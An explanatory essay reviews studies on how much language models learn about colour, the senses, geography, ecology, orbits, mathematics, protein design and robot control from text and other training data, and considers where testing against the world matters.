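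Many current models are poor tests of what text alone can teach, because developers also train them on images. Such a model may have learned from photographs that bananas are yellow. Developers publish so little about their training data that researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues treated the version in their study of colourful objects as text-only, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classes GPT-4 as trained on images too. The clearest evidence therefore comes from models released up to 2023, which are far weaker than today's best. The text they learned from must have contained enough information for the tasks they succeed at, but a better learner might have succeeded at the others with the same text.

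### The arrangement of colour words

Colour scientists describe colours as points in a space called CIELAB, whose three dimensions run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. The further apart two points are, the more different the colours look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether colour words have a similar arrangement inside three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models learned by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones rather than by predicting the next word, but they too were trained only on text.

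A model revises its list of numbers for each word in a series of steps called layers. Abdou and colleagues collected these lists for 18 common colour words, using sentences from the web and simple ones such as "the skirt is red". They calculated how similar the lists were for each of the 153 pairs of words. They then compared these similarities with the distances between the words in CIELAB, where they had placed each word using the names that 51 people gave to 330 colour chips.

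They measured the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's τ. Take two pairs of colours, such as red with pink and red with green. The comparison is concordant if the model and the colour space agree on which pair is more alike, and discordant if they don't. With *C* concordant comparisons, *D* discordant ones and no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

When given colour words in sentences from the web, BERT's best layer scored 0.26, meaning it agreed with the colour space on about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was probably not due to chance. But fastText, a simpler program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. Much of what BERT had learned about colour could therefore be learned from fairly simple patterns in how people use the words.

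Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "black" in "black market", tended to match worse, and those used mostly as adjectives matched better. This makes sense if the information comes from people describing things, since "black market" doesn't describe the colour of anything.

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) describes an experiment close to the story of the octopus that learns colour words ashore. Patel and Pavlick gave models a small world drawn as a grid in text, with a few examples of what "left" meant there, and then tested them on related words such as "right". They did the same with colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could apply several words that the examples hadn't covered. It had apparently learned how the words were related before it was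 shown how any of them applied to the grid. The grid was itself made of text, though, so the experiment only partly reproduced the octopus's move ashore.

Another study from 2021 was less favourable. According to RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, Paik and colleagues suggested that text-based models don't represent the real colours of objects. They blamed reporting bias, which is why film subtitles mention more white elephants than grey ones. The two results are compatible, because knowing that orange lies between red and yellow is different from knowing that carrots are orange. Blind people also know how colours relate to one another better than they know the colours of particular things.

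### Six kinds of sensation

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much the expedition could learn from it about what the inhabitants saw, heard and tasted. To test this with human text, they asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, notes or flavours from 0 to 1. Each request included three human ratings as examples. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

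| What the models compared | Highest correlation with people | What identifies each item |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | A frequency |
| Loudness | 0.89 | A level in decibels |
| Colour | 0.89 | A wavelength or colour code |
| Consonants | 0.57 | A letter or symbol |
| Taste | 0.54 | The name of a flavour |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | The name of an instrument |

The three highest scores are for qualities that can be specified by numbers, which may have made the task easier. The colours appeared as codes such as FF0000, which stands for 255 units of red light and none of green or blue. A purple with the code A020F0 has 160, 32 and 240 units. Somebody who had never seen a colour could subtract one set of numbers from the other and get a rough idea of how different the two colours look. They could also learn from a music textbook that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave. The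 models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and ratios when it explained its answers. The models still inferred all this from what people have written, but ordinary descriptions of sunsets and violins might not have been enough.

The lower scores partly reflect disagreement among people. For consonants, the ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4's 0.57 was about as good as could be expected with these data. There is no such figure for timbre, and the models may simply have known less about how an oboe differs from a bassoon.

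Marjieh and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colours and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15, first in English and then in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and the model divided the blues much as Russian speakers do. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, its English names scored 0.59 against those of English speakers. People in an earlier laboratory study scored 0.73 against the same group. The model overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

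### A map inside a model

A model can contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple program that tries to predict some fact from a model's internal numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, built probes for latitude and longitude in the Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens of text. They entered the names of 39,585 places around the world, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and recorded the numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ in each layer at the end of the name. In the largest model, *n* is 8,192. The probe then estimates latitude as a weighted sum,

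latitude ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

and longitude in the same way with other weights. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights that worked best for one set of places and tested them on places the probe had not met.

They scored the estimates with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average position. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. The typical error as a share of the error from guessing the average is √(1 − *R*²), or 30% for the world and 80% for New York, where most of the places were obscure schools, churches and the like. The same method predicted the years in which historical figures died with an *R*² of 0.84.

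A probe can score well even if the model has no map, because the probe may learn the geography from its own training data. Suppose the model only records which country each place is in. The probe is trained on the true latitudes of hundreds of French towns, so it can learn to put anything French in the middle of France. With enough countries, the results would look like a map of the world. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then used it to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, still well below the 50% that random placement would give. For boroughs of New York it rose from 26% to 43%, which is only a little better than random placement.

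The probe usually put the missing countries in the right direction from other places, but at the wrong distance. The model seems to have some of the geography, but the probe has to learn how to convert it into degrees of latitude and longitude. Someone who worked out a map of Thailand from a table of distances would be in a similar position if they didn't know the scale. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as only weak evidence that the model has a map, since it might instead have overlapping regions, some larger than countries and some smaller.

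Probes can also succeed by memorising their training data. One way to check is to shuffle the correct answers and retrain the probe. If it still does well, its success is weak evidence about the model. Abdou and colleagues ran this check on a probe for the position of colours in CIELAB. For BERT, the share of variation the probe explained was about 0.76 higher with the real colours than with shuffled ones. For simple counts of neighbouring words, it was 0.70 to 0.72 higher.

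Even a genuine map might have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in the models that responded strongly to location or date. In the smallest model, they fixed one of the date units at different values while it completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written, and the predicted decade changed. This is better evidence than a probe's score that the model uses the information, though it concerns dates and not places.

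An earlier study of cities, from 2021, found only limited geographic knowledge in language models, but its largest model was about 200 times smaller than the largest Llama 2. The results so far don't separate repetition from inference. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, and such articles often give the coordinates. The model might have learned a town's position from those coordinates, or inferred it from hundreds of remarks about which places are near each other.

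### Smells, movements and the letter H

Xu and colleagues looked for areas where text is less informative. They took about 4,442 English words that large groups of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations from inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving parts of the body, such as the hands or feet. Four models rated the same words. The table gives the number of scales on which each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other.

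| Scales | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with no particular sense or movement | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Six for the senses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Five for movement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu and colleagues reported some of the correlations between the models' ratings of words and people's average ratings. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, the correlation was above 0.9 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For how much people experience something with their feet or legs, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

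One possible reason for the low scores on movement, Xu and colleagues suggest, is that people seldom write about which parts of their bodies they are using. For example, people who write that they climbed the stairs don't need to add that they used their legs. People also agree less about movement than about the senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) asked students to rate words in sentences and compared each student's ratings with the average of the others. The correlation was about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for movement. But this disagreement can't explain the low movement scores in the table, because Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual people, not with a perfect score.

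A person with no sense of smell could also rate how much people experience flowers by smelling them, because this doesn't require knowing how flowers smell. When Speed and colleagues asked blind and sighted Dutch speakers how much people experience things through vision, the two groups gave similar ratings. So a learner doesn't need sight to give ordinary answers about it, and GPT-3.5's low scores must have some further cause. The model may have learned poorly or interpreted the scales differently from people. Words with several meanings could also have lowered its scores, since a wooden table and a table of data involve the senses very differently. When Trott and Bergen gave GPT-4 each word in a sentence, its ratings matched people's reasonably well.

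In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) tested models on how language itself looks and sounds. In their first example, a model correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines of equal length joined by a horizontal line at the centre, but then said that folding it along a horizontal axis would not give matching halves. The description implies that the halves do match, so the model had repeated a fact correctly but failed to draw an inference from it.

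They then set ten tasks in which a model had to sort 200 items into two groups after seeing 50 examples. In one task, every item in the first group ended with a punctuation mark. In others, the first group contained words that rhymed, or sentences with a stray capital letter. Nobody told the models the rule. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models and more examples made little difference, and asking a model to reason step by step generally lowered its score.

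Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary in her black-and-white room and conclude that they lack a sensory experience of language. That lack doesn't explain most of the failures. A one-line program with no senses can find the sentences that end in "-ly", and a blind person could do it in Braille. The way models receive text is a more likely cause. If "eagerly" arrives as one or two numbers, the model has to learn from other evidence which letters it contains. Rhyme is a better test of a missing sense, because English spelling is a poor guide to sound. Yet Anthropic's text-only model Claude 2 sorted 77.5% of the rhymes correctly, its best result on any of the ten tasks. It could have learned about rhyme from poems.

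### What adding images changed

Images should help most with facts that people can see but seldom write down. Chatterjee and Schockaert (2023), in *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, give shape as an example. GPT-4 seems to fit this pattern. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of 0.76 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. For how easy a word is to picture, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.26. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved more on scales more closely related to vision, and that this relation accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini, compared with the text-only PaLM, it accounted for 26%.

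These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. GPT-3.5 also had much more room to improve on the visual scales than on pleasantness, where it already scored about 0.9, so a better model would probably have made its largest gains on the visual scales even without images. Gemini had images too, but matched people on none of the sensory scales.

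Marjieh and colleagues found no special improvement for colour. GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments of colour was 0.15 higher than the average for the two older models. The gain was 0.16 for pitch and for taste, and 0.14 for consonants. Training on photographs could hardly have improved its judgments of pitch, so they attribute the improvement to better training on text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 also came closer to people's ratings than GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI built to handle images and sound. Every model's ratings in that study differed from people's ratings more than people's ratings differed from one another.

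The results on the H tasks are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 at first scored over 80%, but Lee and Lim couldn't repeat this a few weeks later. GPT-4o then did about as well as GPT-4 had the first time. Lee and Lim compared publicly available models with and without image training, but could not explain the improvement.

A better experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them pictures. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if two such models showed no measurable difference, there would be little basis for claiming that grounding mattered to the task. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest extending such comparisons to sound and smell, and ask how much of what the senses would add is already in language. A model with pictures would still be learning secondhand,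 but it would be closer to the position of the spaceship reader, who had films.

### Testing models on wildlife

In *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?*, Dorm, Millard and colleagues (2026) also tested models on the spaceship reader's subject. They gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro five tasks: predicting whether a species lives in a given place, mapping its range, listing critically endangered species, identifying threats and estimating traits. They checked the trait estimates against two existing databases of birds and mammals. The models beat simple baselines by about 20 percentage points at predicting where species live. They were much worse at drawing range maps, and their classification of threats was only about 10 percentage points better than random guessing.

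Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, covered far more species. The Red List, maintained by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), is the main international record of how close species are to extinction. In August 2025, Uryu questioned GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, without web search, about 21,955 species that experts had assessed in 2022 or 2023. Most of these models can also take in images, so the study tested current products rather than knowledge gained from text alone.

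| Task | Average score of the five models | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the species, with random wrong options | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Classify the species, with closely related wrong options | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Name the Red List category | 27.2% | 42.8% |
| List the countries where it lives | 45.6% | 53.4% |
| Choose the threats to it from a list of 12 | 46.4% | 47.5% |

Always naming the most common Red List category would have given the right answer 32.2% of the time. The models' average score was five points lower, although Uryu writes that it was above this baseline. The best model, GPT-4.1, did beat it. Mistakes were usually small, about one category away from the right answer on average, and the models often called endangered species merely vulnerable.

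At least one of the two figures for threats must be wrong. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers included at least one correct threat, but also that only 4.2% of the threats in an average answer were correct. There are only 12 categories of threat, so any answer with a correct threat must be at least one-twelfth correct, and the average must be at least 7.5% (0.903 ÷ 12). The scores for countries are also hard to reconcile, since accuracy is given as 45.6% but 77% of the countries the models named were reported to be wrong. Comparisons between groups of species are safer, because any fault in the scoring probably affected all the groups.

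The models generally did better on species that people have written more about. They classified 95.6% of vertebrates and 87.5% of fungi correctly. The gap was much wider on countries, where they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. They gave the right Red List category for 50.8% of mammals, 33.5% of amphibians and 19.3% of plants. We would expect this if training does little to teach a model to tell species apart when few texts distinguish them. *Can Large Language Models Bridge the Gap in Environmental Knowledge?* (2025) reports another test, in which all but one model answered every question about climate correctly, while ecology was most models' weakest subject. It suggests that the huge amount of writing about climate on the internet may explain the high scores.

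Factors other than the amount of writing also affect accuracy. The models were better at naming the countries where amphibians live (59.2%) than those where mammals live (51%). Uryu suggests this is because many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges. For a frog that lives only in Madagascar, a model has to name one country, while for a widespread bat it may have to name forty. Birds had the lowest classification score of any vertebrate group, at 93.9%, although people write a great deal about them.

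### Recalling an answer and working it out

Uryu interprets the contrast between the high scores for classification and the low scores for Red List categories as a contrast between retrieving knowledge and reasoning. But the tasks don't cleanly separate the two, because much of the success at classification could come from inference. The first part of a scientific name is the genus, so a model that has never read about a particular oak can tell from the word *Quercus* that it belongs to the beech family. The name gives no clue to a species' Red List category, but the category is a published fact that a model could repeat. Kim and colleagues found much the same contrast in blind adults, who knew features that go with an animal's kind far better than they knew its colour.

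Uryu gave the models only the names of species, but working out a species' Red List category would require evidence about it. Under one of the list's criteria, a species is vulnerable if its numbers have fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and endangered if they have fallen by at least 50%. An examiner could test reasoning by describing an unnamed species whose numbers had fallen by 60% over that period and asking for its category. Uryu also left out models trained specifically to reason, such as OpenAI's o3. Some wrong answers may have accurately repeated a category from before the latest assessment.

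Models do much better when given the relevant text. Gougherty and Clipp (2024), in *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, compared a model with a human reviewer at extracting facts from ecological papers. The model was more than 50 times faster and over 90% accurate for facts that fall into categories, but poor at extracting some kinds of quantity. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* also reports over 90% accuracy for models reading texts about land vertebrates in the Philippines, but much lower accuracy for some groups of animals.

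These tasks differ from Uryu's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that many of the mistakes came from poor recall rather than an inability to read about wildlife. Unlike Young's reader, a model without access to its sources can fail even to repeat what they say, especially about details such as which countries an obscure fungus grows in.

*Combining Observational Data and Language for Species Range Estimation*, by Hamilton, Lange and colleagues, describes a different kind of program that can help show the difference between repetition and inference. They trained it on passages from about 37,900 Wikipedia articles and 15 million wildlife sightings from iNaturalist, a website where people record what they have found. It can map the range of a species from a written description, without any sightings of that species. Some descriptions say where the species lives,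 so the program only has to turn the words into a map. Others describe only the habitat. The hyacinth macaw, for example, prefers semi-open, somewhat wooded country and usually avoids dense, humid forest. The program has to infer which places fit that description, using what it has learned from sightings of other species. People could then check the map by looking for macaws in those places.

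## When a language model can test what it has read

A program that maps the hyacinth macaw's range can't check the map by going to look for macaws, as a person could. In *Large Language Epistemology*, Young treats this as a basic weakness of language models, but exempts programs that play chess or Go. A computer can hold the entire board and the rules, so such a program can try a move, observe the result and adjust how it chooses moves. Young thinks the same is true of many computer games, and adds that people learn from these programs.

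The spaceship reader has learned everything secondhand and has no way to check it, so we can't tell from Young's story which of the two causes the odd inferences. An experiment with the game of Go separates them. In 2016 Google's DeepMind trained a network to predict expert moves from records of human games, then let a copy of it improve by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Both had started from the same records, so the difference came from the checking. But the rules of Go determine the outcome of every game, and a model can't check what it has read about forests in the same way because nobody has a complete set of rules for how a forest behaves.

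### Models that stop at 1913

Researchers can't use an ordinary language model to test what someone could work out from old records alone, because its training data also includes accounts of what happened next. If the model seems to predict a discovery made in 1915, it may be repeating a later account of that discovery. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old writing.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but wrote less coherently. One of its passages on photography gives a temperature for developing a picture in half a second. Half a second is a plausible time for exposing a plate, but developing one took minutes. Anyone with a darkroom would soon have noticed the mistake. However,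 a larger model might have avoided it without testing anything, because the paper attributes the incoherence to the model's small size.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model about nine times as large, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Keeping later knowledge out was difficult, because libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. Turning a text predictor into a chatbot can let in more modern knowledge, because modern people or models usually write the example answers it is trained on. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted only answers built from the words of an old document, plus a few grammatical words such as "the".

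They tested the cutoff with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test measured how much a description of each event surprised a model. If the model gives a description of *B* bytes (roughly, characters) a probability of *p*, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂(*p*) / *B*

A description of 100 characters with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ would score 1.2 bits per character. The models trained on old text gave lower probabilities, and so higher scores, to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly level. Unfamiliar words may explain part of the rise, since any sentence about the internet would surprise a reader from 1913. The other test checked whether a model could identify an event and give its year.

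Neither test requires a model to work anything out. The books of 1913 didn't imply that an archduke would die in Sarajevo the following year, so failing to expect it wasn't a mistake in reasoning. A test of inference would need a discovery for which the evidence was already in print. For example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory of gravity can explain. Einstein accounted for the difference in 1915 without any new observations of the planet. Someone could give TypewriterLM the same figures and ask for an explanation. It would very probably fail, but that would reveal little about the limits of learning from books, because the model answered only 43% of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%.

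The work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier shows those limits better. In 1846 he used other people's observations of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and the Berlin Observatory found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 he explained Mercury's motion in a similar way, by proposing unseen matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Both inferences went beyond the records and looked reasonable on paper, but astronomers needed telescopes to find out that only the first was right.

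### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from another astronomer's measurements, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned about that force. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of the planets' positions. The model predicted orbits almost perfectly in systems it had not been trained on, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

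Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The model could output only positions, so Vafa and colleagues retrained it briefly on examples of forces and looked at how it filled in the rest. A learner that already relied on something like Newton's law should need few examples. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

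The researchers then retrained the model on thousands of simulated systems and used a second program to search for the formula that best matched the model's answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. When they replaced the model with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

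This comparison somewhat favours the simple method. A sun is so much heavier than its planets that a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path, so a planet's positions don't reveal its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training examples. Their other tests are harder to dismiss. For our solar system, they scaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses made no difference, and the model still failed. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the bodies' movements depend on both masses.

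They also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times, with the force on it at ten of those times, and asked for the missing numbers. Most of the answers were poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law, but nobody told them that the numbers were forces, and they mostly failed to recognise the law in the data. These models were among the best available in 2025, and current ones might do better.

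The orbit model had plenty of feedback, because training compared every prediction with the planet's next position. But the feedback tested only positions, and Kepler had already shown that ellipses are enough to predict positions without any knowledge of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained several models on the written moves of 20 million games, and the models' preferred next moves were legal more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers retrained one of the models to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves would have been legal. Predicting legal moves had not required it to keep track of every piece. So a board game isn't automatically exempt from Young's worry, because a program that only reads the written moves is in much the same position as the spaceship reader.

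Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why the orbit model had missed the force. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added small random errors during training so the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many earlier positions it could use.

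When it could use 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of each ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999). Over a short time Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

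To predict a planet's next position from only the last two, a model still needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. If it has the last 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along that curve.

Liu and colleagues' model learned about planets secondhand, just as Vafa and colleagues' model did, so secondhand learning alone can't explain why the earlier model failed. But Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass. If the masses varied, the model would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly the sun pulls. The researchers also already knew Newton's law and knew to look for force. The model given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, so anyone judging them by their predictions alone would have chosen the 100-position model,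 which used ellipses.

### Mathematics, where there is nothing to visit

People can make mistakes of inference in mathematics even when they have all the information they need. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had seen only the first 40 results might conclude that the formula always gives a prime. This is the same kind of mistake as expecting a fox on every morning walk, but anyone can correct the mathematical one with pencil and paper.

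A proof covers all cases at once. A proof in the language Lean is detailed enough for a program called the kernel to check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Lean's website describes Tau Ceti, a project in which people choose the direction, AI systems write and review proofs, and the kernel checks them.

The most famous result obtained in this way concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the sum

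ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum works only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every value of *s* at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for the first ten trillion zeros, but this did not rule out a counterexample further out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), on the website Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities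 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Claude had learned mathematics from what people had written, but mathematics isn't an external domain that a reader knows only secondhand. The definition of the zeta function determines where every zero is, whereas a description of a forest leaves things out. Mathematicians have no better access to the zeros than this definition, so a reader who has it isn't missing anything that others have seen. Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, except that the rules of mathematics allow endlessly many positions.

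People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which they added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean can't check whether that statement matches what Riemann had in mind, so mathematicians have to.

A proof checker such as Lean would help the spaceship reader only with logic. It could confirm that a conclusion about an oak's age follows from claims in two books, but not that either book is right.

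### Proteins that did or did not bind

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Designers look for a chain that folds into the right shape to attach to a target, such as a molecule that helps a cancer avoid the immune system. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design such shapes by reasoning and writing code.

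In the main experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five targets and marked where a small protein should attach. The model wrote code that produced three-dimensional shapes. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised programs helped choose which candidates to make. Onava, OpenAI's research partner, tested 322 candidates in the laboratory. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of those were for one target and only one was for another.

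The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of GPT-6.2 and the specialised programs together. Choosing candidates more strictly could have raised it without improving the model. OpenAI notes that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing shapes, reported higher success rates, but that such rates depend on how researchers choose candidates and what they count as binding.

A low success rate matters much less when somebody can test the designs. Without testing, nobody would have known which 35 to keep. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 will bind is 1 − 0.891²⁰, or about 90%. Designs for the same target probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a laboratory can find a protein that binds when about nine in ten designs fail.

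Some scientists suspect that part of the model's success comes from reproducing training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. So in a second experiment, researchers asked GPT-6.2 for amino acids to fit three new shapes, and 14 of 107 proteins bound. For one shape, the model proposed two versions that differed at 44 positions, and Infobae reports that both showed signs of binding. Because the shape was new, the model could not have copied a known protein that had it, though it might have reused parts of others. The laboratory result can't show how the model arrived at a design, but it is a physical test of the design itself.

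### Moving a simulated robot

Young gives spatial reasoning as an example of what language models lack. When people are told where several objects are, they work out the arrangement by picturing it or drawing it. *Large Language Epistemology* calls this reasoning "unavailable to LLMs", because they learn how words and pictures go together, not how objects do. Young makes an exception for driverless cars, whose software keeps a three-dimensional model of the road and updates it from sensors.

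In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested how well nine language models could control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong describes the set-up in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models controlled it by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The researchers then changed the rooms and the lighting and scored ten attempts at each task.

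The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages. They were much worse at picking things up. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms rather than closing its fingers round it.

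Avoiding packages in an unfamiliar warehouse requires some spatial reasoning, so such reasoning is no longer "unavailable" to the best language models. Another test, of a general model, came even closer to Young's exemption for games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast let GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. The game paused while the model studied screenshots and its character's position, and the model finished the game in 3,336 steps. It may have read people's solutions to the puzzles, but it still had to move its character through the rooms.

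None of this shows that anyone could learn spatial reasoning from text alone, because these models had also learned from images and could see the results of their actions. A language model with a camera and practice runs resembles the driverless car more than the program Young described.

The models' results on whole jobs fit Young's worry better. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese report, describes another test from November 2026, Robots' Last Exam, with 16 whole jobs in places such as a café or a laboratory. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs. When they controlled a simulated robot's arms and body, none of the nine models completed any. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 46 of 80 separate short tasks, or 57.5%. At that rate, a job of five independent steps would succeed about 6% of the time (0.575⁵).

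Some of the failures may have more to do with the controls than with the model. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Robocurve let GPT-6.2 Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With these controls, the same model stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that GPT-6 Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most robot work.

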